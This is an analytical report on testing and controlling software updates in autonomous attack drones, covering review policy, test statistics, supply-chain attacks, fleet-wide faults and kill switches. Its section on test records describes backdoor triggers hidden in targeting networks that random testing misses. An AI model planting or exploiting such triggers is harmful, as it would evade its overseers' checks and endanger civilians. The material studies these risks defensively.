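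To judge whether a drone can distinguish soldiers from civilians, lawyers also need engineers to give them test results for civilian objects. Results from the old version may no longer be true of the new one.

Britain has ratified the protocol, and in 2024 its Ministry of Defence added a policy on dependable AI, JSP 936. The policy covers a system's whole life, from planning and data to use and updates, so a project team can't treat safety as settled at the first approval. Under the policy, the team has to judge how much new evidence each update needs, without having to decide whether the updated drone is a new weapon. It may judge badly when an edit looks trivial.

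In a memo on 28 September 2026, the Pentagon limited repeat safety reviews of weapons and other equipment for stopping hostile drones. The armed services will not review a system's safety again if its configuration and intended use have stayed the same, "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's press release. The memo does not cover attack drones, but it shows how the Pentagon treats repeat reviews when in a hurry.

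Whether a software change ends the exemption depends on what "configuration" means, a word that the summary in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* leaves out. If every software version and every group of settings is a separate configuration, any edit ends the exemption. If the word refers mainly to the equipment, an official could approve a new version based on an old review.

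The table applies each rule to the threshold edit. The last column is inference, since none of these documents discusses such a case.

| Rule | What leads to a fresh check | Would lowering the threshold to 0.60 do so? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | A substantial difference from what officials approved | Probably not |
| Directive 3000.09, testing | Any change after the first operational tests | Yes, but the check may be light |
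| Article 36 | A "new" weapon | Probably not |
| JSP 936 | Assurance continues throughout the system's life | It should, in whatever depth the team chooses |
| Counter-drone memo | A material change that creates a new risk | Only if somebody recognises the risk |

The memo's test is also circular, because an official has to know whether a change creates a new risk before deciding whether to hold the review that would reveal it. The official can guess whether a new warhead creates one, but nobody can tell by looking whether one altered number in the weights does.

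A simple fix would be to run a regression test automatically whenever the software's fingerprint changes. Officials would then use any change in the drone's behaviour to decide whether to order a fuller review, regardless of the size of the edit. Changes that crews make to settings near the front would also need to trigger the test, or the threshold could still change without one.

As a broader remedy, CSIS proposes treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would prevent an army from assuming that a drone is the same weapon just because its airframe and warhead haven't changed. Officials would still have to decide when a software update makes it a different weapon.

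### Code that an AI wrote

Changes also arrive faster when AI writes the code. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, treats AI-written code as "unverified input". (The Trump administration uses "Department of War" for the Department of Defense.) A person must review and approve any AI-made change to functions critical to safety or security, and the developers remain fully accountable for the result.

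This rule suits targeting software well because it depends on what a change affects, regardless of its size. If an AI replaced "and" with "or" in the rule for attacking, a person would have to approve the edit, assuming the programme classed the rule for attacking as safety-critical. If a programmer typed 0.60 by hand, the change would go through ordinary code review instead.

The rule is hard to apply to learned weights because a reviewer can't read them. For AI functions, the instruction relies on performance benchmarks. A programme must meet these before deployment and keep monitoring them during use.

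The instruction also covers the developer's own network. Programmes must keep a verifiable record of how they built each version, and testers must attack the source code repositories and build tools. Programmes that use automated checks still need periodic tests by independent government teams. Research and prototype software is exempt until it enters acquisition or operational use, but soldiers sometimes try prototypes in the field before then, as they did with NGC2.

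The software modernisation lead at a Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, said in GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* that teams there reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it enters use. That figure doesn't measure how many faults remain in the code they accept.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a drone has a fixed chance *p* of making a wrong attack in each trial, and the trials don't affect one another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a wrong attack is:

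(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5 per cent after 2,995 trials. So after about 3,000 trials without a wrong attack, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate is 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

| Trials, none with a wrong attack | Highest error rate still plausible, at 95% confidence | Wrong attacks at that rate in 10,000 attacks |
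|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 11 | about 950 |
| 100 | about 1 in 34 | about 295 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 | about 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 10 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 |

One wrong attack during the series raises the number of trials needed to support the 1-in-1,000 claim from about 3,000 to about 4,750. Few armies could fly that many live trials for every update. A weapon that makes a wrong attack in 1 of every 100 trials on average would have a 37 per cent chance of passing a test of 100 flights.

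A simulator can run 3,000 trials overnight, but the reliability of the results depends on how realistic the simulated scenes are. Trials also have to vary. If testers fly 3,000 times over the same range with the same four buses, they learn much more about how the drone responds to those buses than about how it would respond to city traffic.

Regression tests avoid part of this problem because they compare two versions on the same scenes. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold raised the number of civilian objects the rule accepted from about 1 to about 20, so a tester comparing the two versions would see the mistake at once.

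But suppose the test scenes contained only the example's 20 armoured vehicles. The original version would accept 16 of them and the faulty version 19. The testers would record the mistake as an improvement and might recommend the faulty version to other units.

A competent regression test would therefore catch most of the accidental edits described so far, including the "or" mistake and the inverted target list, if the test scenes included civilians and places outside the permitted area. It would miss a mistake that was also in the approved version, or one that appeared only in kinds of scenes the test didn't include.

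A backdoor defeats this kind of testing because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. If the trigger is an object that appears in one scene in a million, 3,000 random trials have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, and testers would need about 3 million trials for a 95 per cent chance. A computed pattern is even less likely to appear by chance, because a grid of just 100 black or white squares can take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ forms.

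In that case the testers' figure would be correct, because the drone's error rate over ordinary scenes would be below 1 in 1,000. But the enemy would choose when to display the trigger. To find a backdoor, testers have to search for one, for example by computing which small patterns make the software put many different pictures in the same category. Jha and colleagues showed with driving software that directed searches can succeed where random ones fail. Such searches could still miss a trigger designed to stay hidden.

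### Weapons that keep learning

All these figures apply to one fixed version of the software. A weapon that keeps learning after delivery changes its own weights, so its test results are for an earlier version of the model. Learning to recognise newly camouflaged trucks may make a network worse at telling trucks from buses, even if none of the new pictures contains a bus.

If 100 drones each learned from their own flights, the army would soon have 100 different models. Showing that each had an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 300,000 error-free trials in total, and the drones would keep changing during the tests. Signatures would help little, since the developers can't sign weights that don't exist yet. An enemy could also train the drones to behave wrongly by controlling what their sensors picked up.

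An army can avoid most of this by freezing the weights during missions. Drones would bring back pictures or transmit them, developers would train a new version at base, and testers would check it before anyone loaded it. The drones would adapt more slowly, perhaps in days instead of minutes. Single-use drones lose little, because they have no later mission on which to use what they learned.

### Proving that code is correct

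A mathematical proof can cover every situation a program might encounter, including those that tests miss. Engineers state a precise requirement, for example that the camera program can never write to the memory that holds the flight controls. They then prove that the code meets this requirement for every possible input, and a proof-checking program verifies each step.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Its teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a crew. The design centred on seL4, a small program that controls which parts of a computer's memory other programs can reach. Researchers had proved that seL4's code does what its specification requires. The teams used it to keep the helicopter's programs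 apart and wrote critical code with tools that rule out common memory errors, but they did not prove every program on board correct.

DARPA then gave a team of professional hackers six weeks to attack the helicopter and let them start inside the part of its computer that ran the camera. They could not break out of that part or interfere with the flight. Before the rebuild, attackers could take control of the helicopter fairly easily.

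The result is strong evidence that isolation works, and a targeting drone could use the same method. Developers could prove that no camera driver can overwrite the confidence threshold, or that the software never permits an attack outside the permitted area. But the proof would assume that the drone's position data is correct and that its memory works properly. A false satellite signal can make the position data wrong, and Rowhammer can corrupt the memory.

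No comparable proof can show that a neural network recognises its targets correctly, because nobody can write the requirement precisely enough. It would have to specify which grids of pixel values show a military truck, at every angle and in every kind of light. Anyone who could write that would have little need for the network. Researchers can prove narrower claims, such as that slight changes in brightness will not alter how a network classifies a particular picture, but the original classification may be wrong.

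Engineers can also prove that a program performs the network's multiplications correctly, but the proof would hold for any weights, including weights an attacker had altered.

### Looking for tampering after a crash

If prevention and testing both fail, investigators can still try to find out whether somebody tampered with the model. Researchers at Georgia Tech built a tool to do this, called FIRA, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It is meant for use after a crash, so it can't prevent the first wrong attack, but it could help an army decide whether to ground its other drones.

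A drone that hits its target rarely leaves a readable computer for investigators to examine. An army could help them by keeping an exact copy of everything it loaded onto each drone. The copy would preserve evidence of any tampering before launch, but not of a bit that changed in memory during the flight.

### What waiting costs

Soldiers can die while they wait for a software fix, as they did at Dhahran. The Army had already released the corrected Patriot software but had not yet delivered it there, so the case is better evidence for fast delivery than for lighter testing.

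The counter-drone memo is based on the concern that bureaucracy moves too slowly. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Under the memo, legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. Officials can grant interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and they must use relevant results from other services. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the applicant must notify the defense secretary's office. The memo doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety.

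Most of these measures save time without weakening the tests. Reusing another service's results is sensible if the software is identical, and a deadline can reveal a request that is delayed only because nobody has acted on it.

The incentives are more worrying. A corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). According to the Pentagon's summary, the September memo requires a written reason for each refusal. The summary mentions no matching requirement for approvals. An official who delays or refuses a new software version therefore has more to explain than one who approves it. Pressure for speed is also growing elsewhere in the Pentagon. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare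 Through Project Agincourt* (National Law Review) reports that a new office for uncrewed systems must design a buying process around rapid testing and fielding.

An invented example shows how much the length of a test matters. Suppose an update would save two soldiers' lives a week, but has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault that would kill 100 people. The army can choose between three plans:

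| Plan | Expected deaths from delay | Expected deaths from the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overnight regression test that catches 90% of such faults | about 0.3 | 0.1 | about 0.4 |
| Three-week trial that catches 99% | 6 | 0.01 | about 6 |

On these numbers, the overnight test is the best plan, and the three-week trial is worse than no test. The trial would be better than the overnight test only if the fault could kill more than about 6,000 people. The army could also load the update onto a few drones first, which would reduce the harm from a fault the overnight test missed.

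The case for speed is weaker for attack drones than for the defences the memo covers, because a base under attack has to respond with whatever it has. An army with a doubtful update for its attack drones can usually keep flying the old version for another night while it tests the new one.

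## Would one fault spread to many drones?

A fault can reach many drones because they all run the same file, or because one infected machine passes it to another. An army can load an update onto a few drones first to try to keep any fault from reaching the rest. Even without a shared fault, many weapons can misbehave together if each one reacts to what the others do.

### The same average, two very different risks

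In this invented example, an army launches 500 drones, and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong thing. Suppose first that the causes are separate, such as a dirty lens on one drone and a damaged memory chip on another. The average number of failures is:

500 × 0.01 = 5

The number of drones that fail varies only a little from launch to launch. It exceeds 10 about once in 75 launches, and the chance that all 500 fail is 1 in 10^1000.

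Now suppose that the only possible cause of failure is the software, which is identical in all 500 drones and has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that makes every copy attack the wrong thing. The average number of failures is still 5. But of every 100 such software versions, about 99 would cause no failures and one would cause 500.

The fleet with separate faults gives its army plenty of warning, because a few drones go wrong at almost every launch. The fleet with a shared fault may have a perfect record until the day it fails. If the army issued a new version every week, each with the same 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one fleet-wide failure within a year would be:

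1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 41 per cent

Most real fleets fall between these extremes, because identical copies fail together only if they encounter the same conditions. The eight F-22s failed together because they all crossed the date line on the same deployment. The Patriot's clock error grew with the time since the last restart, so a battery that its crew had restarted that morning could still track a Scud. Drones in one large raid are like the F-22s because they fly over the same ground in the same light.

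### Spread through a supplier's updates

In July 2025 a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front announced that intruders had broken into its servers. The group modifies the firmware of commercial DJI drones for use in the war. Its firmware, 1001, removes DJI's limits on height and distance and helps the drone cope with false satellite signals, but it doesn't choose targets. Technicians at service centres install it from special laptops, which receive new versions from the group's server.

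The intruders displayed false messages on the laptops and then disabled the system, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The group told the service centres to disconnect their laptops, so installation stopped. A later report in The Record described the interruption as brief.

Most of the other details come from the developers themselves. They called the risk that the intruders had planted malicious code "extremely low", and later said they had checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. They also claimed to have converted about 200,000 drones by March 2025. Sam Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, had questioned an earlier claim of 90,000, calling it unverifiable. No published account describes a drone changing its target or behaving differently in any way because of the attack.

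Euromaidan Press' *UK tech is protecting Ukrainian drones from Russian hackers in real-time* reports a warning from the journalist David Hambling that a similar attack could plant malware in the drones themselves, with "catastrophic results for 200,000 Russian DJI quadcopters". The malware could not have reached them all at once, because a technician has to connect each drone to a laptop. In *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, Oleg Shakirov calculated from the group's figures that its centres were converting about 560 drones a day that spring. An altered file would have reached those drones and any older ones that came back for an update. The developers would have had time to notice, but one day's work would already have affected more drones than the invented fleet contains.

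In late October 2026, the German company Quantum Systems discovered an attack in which intruders had disguised a malicious file as an update to QBase, the program its customers use to plan flights. Both Ukraine and the German armed forces fly the company's Vector reconnaissance drone. According to Financial Times sources cited in Babel's *FT*, the company told customers that its own update server had distributed the file. TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* reports that the file reached servers belonging to the German armed forces and other customers, but security checks found it before it reached any aircraft.

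Rzeczpospolita's *Producent dronów dla armii Niemiec i Ukrainy zaatakowany. Flota dronów uziemiona* explains that inspectors had noticed an update nobody had planned. An intruder who altered a scheduled update instead would not have given them that warning.

The German armed forces reportedly grounded all their Quantum Systems drones for a time. The defence ministry did not comment on that report, according to UA.News' *Quantum Systems reports cyberattack in Germany* (2026). The company said the incident posed no risk to users and that the fleet was operational again. Nobody has publicly identified the intruders.

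This is the best public evidence that a malicious file can spread through a military drone maker's own update system. It is much weaker evidence that such a file would change what a weapon attacks, because the file got no further than the planning servers and the Vector is a reconnaissance drone. The reported grounding was itself serious. As Vignard had warned in 2017, one intrusion can take a whole class of equipment out of use while investigators look for the cause.

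### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

An accidental fault can spread by the same route, and much faster. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty file to computers running its Falcon program, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). About 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Microsoft estimated that this was under 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported.

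The file contained settings specifying what suspicious activity Falcon should look for, not a new version of the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the settings, which could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, and the program, which supplied only 20.

The mismatch had been there since February but had caused no trouble, because every earlier settings file accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to look there. One of the new settings required a particular value there. The program looked for a 21st item in a list of 20, read past the end of the list, and crashed the computer.

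CrowdStrike's tests missed the fault for the same reason. All 12 of its automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st position. A separate program that checks settings files approved the new one because it was built on the wrong assumption that Falcon would supply 21 items. CrowdStrike also puts each new version of Falcon through Microsoft's certification tests, but those tests use the settings files that exist at the time. Similarly, if an army approves a drone's program in spring and changes its target list in summer, the approval tests will not have covered the new list.

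CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages. It now sends each new file to one group of customers' computers at a time, pausing to collect data before moving to the next group. Customers can also decide when and where they receive such files.

CrowdStrike's failure is good evidence that a tiny mistake in a settings file can pass several checks and reach millions of machines. But those computers stopped working, so the case doesn't show that machines with such a fault would keep working with the wrong aim.

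### Spread from one machine to another

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four models of walking robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot. The researchers said an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

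AHA!, a group of security researchers, reports in its formal disclosure, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), that every robot of those models with current firmware had the flaw. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre report in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) that the robots also shared the same built-in secret keys, so anyone who learned them from one robot could use them on all the others. Unitree said on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes, but AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates had not repaired this flaw.

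Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarted a robot, and the spread from robot to robot was a prediction. In 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, came closer to showing it. He found new flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid and used them to make one robot attack another. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that he tried this with only two robots in the same room. Unitree has fixed the part of the problem in its online service, but the flaws in the robot's firmware are harder to fix.

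Whether an infection of this kind dies out or grows depends on how many other machines each infected machine infects on average, a number that epidemiologists call *R*:

*R* = machines that come within range × chance of infecting each one

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each infected robot comes within range of 10 others. If it has a 5 per cent chance of infecting each, *R* is 0.5, and an outbreak reaches an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 robots, including the first. If the chance is 30 per cent, *R* is 3. The first robot infects 3, those infect 9, and after five rounds the total is 364, provided that enough uninfected robots remain within range. The owners could stop that outbreak by repairing slightly more than two thirds of the robots, which would bring *R* below 1.

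Single-use drones have few chances to infect one another in flight. Those over Zaporizhzhia were not transmitting, and a drone can't infect others after it explodes. Drones that coordinate by radio would be more exposed, and so would drones stored side by side with their radios on. Most strike drones today are more likely to be infected by the laptop that prepares them for flight than by another drone.

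Russian operators say that Ukraine already plants malware on its drones to attack crews that capture them. Russian crews sometimes recover Ukrainian drones brought down by jamming and reprogram them for their own use. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* relays a Telegram post by a Russian project that trains drone operators. The post claims that some captured drones damage the USB port of any computer they are plugged into, and that others block reprogramming. It also describes malware that stays hidden until the Russians launch the drone, then lets Ukrainian forces take control of it or locate its operator.

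A Forbes article presents the malware as a new Ukrainian tactic, but the evidence is a video on social media and a Reddit post, according to Euromaidan Press. Neither account cites an independent examination of an infected drone. The Telegram post mentions worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, but none of the effects it lists involves copying. The claims plausibly describe booby traps, but they are not evidence that malware has spread from one drone to another.

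### Armed systems that react to one another

On 6 May 2010 an automated share trade set off reactions among high-speed trading programs, and the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* warns that autonomous weapons might set one another off in the same way and possibly start a "flash war".

Suppose two armies station armed drones along a border, and both sides' software allows a drone to attack anything that has fired on its own side. One drone mistakes a tractor across the border for a tank and attacks it. Drones on the other side attack that drone, its neighbours attack them, and the fighting spreads along the border. Apart from the first mistake, every drone has followed its rules. Giving the two fleets different software would not prevent this, because the drones are reacting to each other's attacks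 and need not share a fault.

Something similar happened on a very small scale in Iraq in 2003, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. The radar and the F-16 were on the same side. The exchange ended after those two steps, and a person fired the missile.

The comparison with a stock market is too hopeful in one way, because no authority can suspend both sides' weapons in a war. After the crash, regulators introduced automatic halts that stop trading when prices plunge, and every trader on an exchange has to obey them. The comparison is also too alarming in another way, because a drone has little ammunition, whereas a trading program can place thousands of orders. Even if 500 single-use drones reacted badly to one another, they could make at most 500 attacks unless a person or an automatic launcher sent more. Drones that carry several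 missiles, and guns on the ground, would raise that limit.

The single-use drones in the published accounts from Ukraine look for targets such as vehicles and fuel tanks, and nobody reports that they respond to enemy fire. A flash war is therefore a reasonable worry for future weapons that react to attacks, but so far that worry rests on an analogy.

### What limits the spread, and what it costs

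The table covers the same invented fleet of 500 drones, on the assumption that each new software version has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that makes every copy fail.

| How the army uses the fleet | Chance that a shared fault strikes | Drones that fail if it does | Average failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same version in all 500 at once | 1% | 500 | 5 |
| 5% of the fleet first; crews notice a fault 9 times in 10 | 1% | 25, or 500 if nobody notices | about 0.7 |
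| Five independent models, 100 drones each | about 5% | usually 100 | 5 |
| Ten waves of 50; crews always notice a fault after the first wave | 1% | 50 | 0.5 |

**Release to a few units first.** Five per cent of the fleet is 25 drones. If crews notice a fault nine times in ten, the average number of failures is:

0.01 × (0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 500) = 0.725

Whether nine in ten is realistic depends on the fault. The mistyped threshold in the earlier example would cause about 13 wrong attacks among 25 drones, instead of one or two, and crews would almost certainly notice if they saw what the drones hit. But a drone with no data link sends nothing back, so somebody would have to fly a camera over the area afterwards. If the fault made only 1 drone in 100 attack the wrong thing, there would be a 78 per cent chance that none of the 25 did so.

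A dormant backdoor would pass this check, and the army would then load the same file onto the other 475 drones. If the trigger again appears in one scene in a million and each of the 25 drones sees 1,000 scenes, the chance that any of them sees the trigger is about 2.5 per cent. Even if one did, the crew might dismiss a single wrong attack as an ordinary error.

The main drawback is delay. Combat drones receive new firmware constantly, and while the army tests a fix for a new kind of jamming on the first 25, the other 475 fly without it. The army also has to choose the 25 carefully. If they all fly over the same empty front line, it will learn little about how the software behaves near a town.

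Signed updates require an army to guard the signing keys, and they fail if an intruder is already inside the supplier's network. According to SWP (2025), a German research institute, Russian spies got into the software company SolarWinds between 2019 and 2020 and used one of its updates to send malicious code to the American agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's own systems were well protected, but it trusted the updates from its supplier.

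**Returning to the earlier version** of the software lets an army recover quickly from a bad update, if each drone keeps a copy. This works only for drones still on the ground, and only if the designers planned for it. According to Shakirov, nobody could restore a drone's original software after installing the 1001 firmware. An earlier version may also contain the same fault. Going back to CrowdStrike's previous settings file would have avoided the crashes, but the mismatch between 20 and 21 would have remained in the program until another file exposed it. Attackers may also want to reinstall an old version because they know its weaknesses, so the drone needs a signed order before it goes back.

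**Different models within one fleet.** Dividing the 500 drones equally among five separately developed models makes a failure of all 500 extremely unlikely. It doesn't lower the average number of drones that fail, because any of the five models could have a fault. Failures of 100 drones would happen about five times as often as failures of all 500 would with a single model. Using five models is still better if 500 simultaneous wrong attacks would be more than five times as bad as 100, for instance because they could widen a war.

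Each model needs its own tests, so five models would need about 15,000 clean trials, instead of 3,000, to support the 1-in-1,000 claim for each. The calculation also assumes that the models fail independently. If the developers train all five on the same mislabelled pictures, all five may attack the same wrong targets. An intruder on an update server that supplies every model could also alter all five files in a single break-in.

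An army can limit how many drones it launches before checking the results, or how many times a reusable drone may fire before it returns. These limits reduce the harm from accidents, backdoors and chain reactions, even if nobody knows what the fault is. They work best when a separate program, which the targeting software can't overwrite, counts the shots. Otherwise, a fault that causes the software to select the wrong targets might also remove the limit.

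Limiting how many drones an army launches at once would make its attacks less effective. Armies send many drones together because air defences can shoot down only so many at a time, and ten waves of 50 are easier to stop than one wave of 500. A pause between waves also gives the enemy time to move. Commanders would be under the most pressure to drop the limit in a large attack, when a shared fault could do the most harm.

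## Could anyone stop an attack already under way?

To stop a drone that has already locked on to a bus by mistake, someone has to notice the error, decide to act and get a cancel order to the drone before it hits. Launching fewer drones at a time does not help at that stage.

### How long an operator has

In the trials that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, each drone had to lock on from at least 500 metres away, as the Hindustan Times reported. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 27.8 metres a second, so the time from lock-on to impact is:

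500 ÷ 27.8 ≈ 18 seconds

The operator can't use all of the 18 seconds before the drone arrives. Suppose the video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, the cancel order takes another 0.3 seconds to reach the drone, and the drone needs 2 seconds to pull away. The operator then has 15.4 seconds to act. At 200 km/h, the drone would arrive in 9 seconds, and the same delays would leave the operator 6.4 seconds.

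Fifteen seconds is enough for someone who is watching only that drone and can see the target clearly. But the target looks smallest at the moment of lock-on. A camera with a 60-degree view and a picture 1,280 pixels wide shows the back of a bus as only 5 or 6 pixels wide at 500 metres. At 200 metres it is about 14 pixels wide, but by then the operator has less than 5 seconds left after the delays. A zoom lens would help, but without one the operator may have to either cancel on a guess or wait until it is almost too late.

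Suppose the same operator has twenty drones and each check takes 5 seconds. If all twenty lock on at once, the operator can check three before time runs out for the rest. If they lock on at different times over a minute, the operator can check at most fifteen. If they lock on at even intervals over an hour, the operator has three minutes for each and can check them all. Armies often send drones together, so the operator will tend to have the least time per drone in the largest attacks.

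In January Chinese state television showed a swarm of more than 200 drones that it said a single soldier controlled. Nobody has independently verified the claim. One person checking 200 targets at 5 seconds each would need almost 17 minutes.

If the army requires approval for each drone's attack, the seventeen drones that nobody checks don't attack, but if drones attack unless a supervisor objects, all seventeen do. When an operator is overworked, the army therefore misses some targets under an approval rule, while bystanders may die under a supervision rule.

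When a drone has no data link, as at Zaporizhzhia or in last-stage guidance under jamming, its operators have no time to intervene. Only limits loaded before launch can then stop the drone, unless somebody shoots it down.

### The available stops and what defeats them

| Stop | What it does | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before attack | The drone waits until a person agrees | A person who trusts a wrong label, or an edit that removes the step |
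| Cancellation during the attack | A person calls the drone off | Too little time, jamming, or software that ignores the order |
| Limits on area, time and target type | The software refuses anything outside them | An altered setting, a false position, or a wrong target inside the limits |
| Self-deactivation | The drone disarms itself after a set time or when it loses contact | A fault in the computer that runs it; an enemy may also be able to trigger it by jamming |
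| Separate safety circuit | A second chip withholds the firing current | A false position, or a wrong target in a permitted place |

Most of these stops depend on the software that may be at fault. Defense One makes this point about software "kill switches", which work only while the communications link holds and the weapon still responds to commands. An intruder who can lower a confidence threshold can probably also delete the code that carries out a cancel order.

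A time limit is less precise than a boundary on a map but harder to defeat. A drone that flies at 100 km/h and disarms itself after ten minutes can't attack anything more than about 17 kilometres from its launch point, ignoring wind. False satellite signals don't change that, because the limit depends only on a clock. However, a short limit also reduces the drone's useful range. An army that wants its drones to search for an hour at that speed has to accept that they could attack targets up to 100 kilometres away.

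Arms control rules already require some landmines to deactivate themselves. Since 1996, a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts especially harmful arms, has covered antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 9 in 10 of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The backup can simply be a battery that runs flat, since a programming error cannot recharge it. A drone's designers could similarly power the detonator from a small cell that lasts only as long as the mission.

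A separate safety circuit takes this idea further. The current that fires the warhead has to pass through a switch, and a small chip with its own clock and its own position sensor controls that switch:

The warhead can fire only if the time since launch is within the limit, the drone is inside the permitted area, and no cancel order has arrived.

The targeting computer has no connection that would let it change the chip's memory. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" before the area condition, as in the earlier example, the targeting software would let the drone attack outside the boundary, but the warhead wouldn't explode there. The drone could still hurt someone by hitting them at 100 km/h.

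Inside the permitted area, the circuit doesn't protect against the mistyped threshold or the inverted target list, because a clock and a position sensor can't distinguish a bus from an armoured vehicle. To check the type of target, the circuit would need a camera and a second neural network. That would add cost, and it would help only if the two networks didn't make the same mistakes.

The permitted area also changes with every mission, so crews need a way to load it into the chip. If they load it from the laptop that prepares the targeting software, malware on that laptop can alter both the area and the software. A separate loading device would avoid this. Its cost is modest for an aircraft worth millions, but a much larger burden for a unit that fits $150 guidance modules to hundreds of cheap drones.

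### A cancel channel is also a way in

A drone needs a radio receiver to get a cancel order, and an enemy can attack that receiver. The danger depends on what the channel can do. An intruder on an ordinary data link can do whatever an operator can. Designers could instead build a receiver that can pass only a "stop" message to the targeting computer. An enemy who broke into that channel could cancel attacks on their own tanks but couldn't direct the drone at anyone.

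Each drone could carry its own random stop code, which its operator also holds. If the code is 128 binary digits long, a single guess has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of being right. An enemy who recovers a code from a wreck gains nothing, because it works only for that drone. The designers also have to decide what a drone does after it receives the code. A drone that falls on a town with its warhead still armed may be no safer than one that flies on, so the code should also disarm the warhead.

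Good codes don't help if jamming keeps the order from arriving. The army then has to choose what silence means:

- **Continue unless told to stop.** The drone works under jamming, but nobody can call it off there.
- **Stop unless told to continue.** The drone is safe when it loses contact, but any jammer can defeat it.

Armies that adopted last-stage guidance to beat jamming are unlikely to accept a rule that lets a jammer stop every drone. A compromise would let a drone that loses contact still hit a target that a person has already approved, but not choose a new one. This would keep most of the value of last-stage guidance but remove the main advantage of an autonomous weapon.

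A drone that only receives signals doesn't give away its position by transmitting, but it also sends no video, so the operator can't see that it has picked a bus as its target. A stop order can still help if the operator learns of the error another way. Suppose an army launches 50 drones over twenty minutes, and an observer sees the first three hit civilian cars. The army could recall any of the other 47 that hadn't struck yet, without knowing what was wrong with them. A simple stop channel is therefore more useful against a fault shared by many drones than against one drone's mistake, which is over before anyone knows about it.

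### The Patriot crews of 2003

A person assigned to stop an attack will do so only if they doubt the machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had a reason to trust it, because the Tornado did not reply to the coded signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The missing reply seemed to confirm the computer's label, though a broken transmitter would also have caused it.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. This was because a crew facing a heavy missile attack has no time for debate. But even if the crew had wanted to check the software, it had few ways to do so. According to the British inquiry, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider airspace picture.

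Defense One points out that Patriot operators had physical access to the system and could disable it to prevent further shootdowns, even if it had stopped responding to commands. Operators can't physically reach a drone in flight. With single-use drones, they can stop launching more, but that doesn't protect people from the drones already on their way.

### How easily people change their minds

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) describes an experiment that tested this kind of trust directly. Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed volunteers a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then showed one again without its mark. Each volunteer identified it as an enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion and could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

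The robot's opinions were random, but volunteers reversed their answer in about two thirds of the cases where it disagreed with them. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, and their final answers about 50 per cent. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilian victims beforehand and urged them to treat the task as real.

These volunteers were not trained crews, and no lives were at stake. They could also check the robot's assessment only against a fading memory, whereas a drone operator can look at the picture again. But if the picture shows only a blurred vehicle a few pixels wide, the operator might be almost as unsure as the volunteers were.

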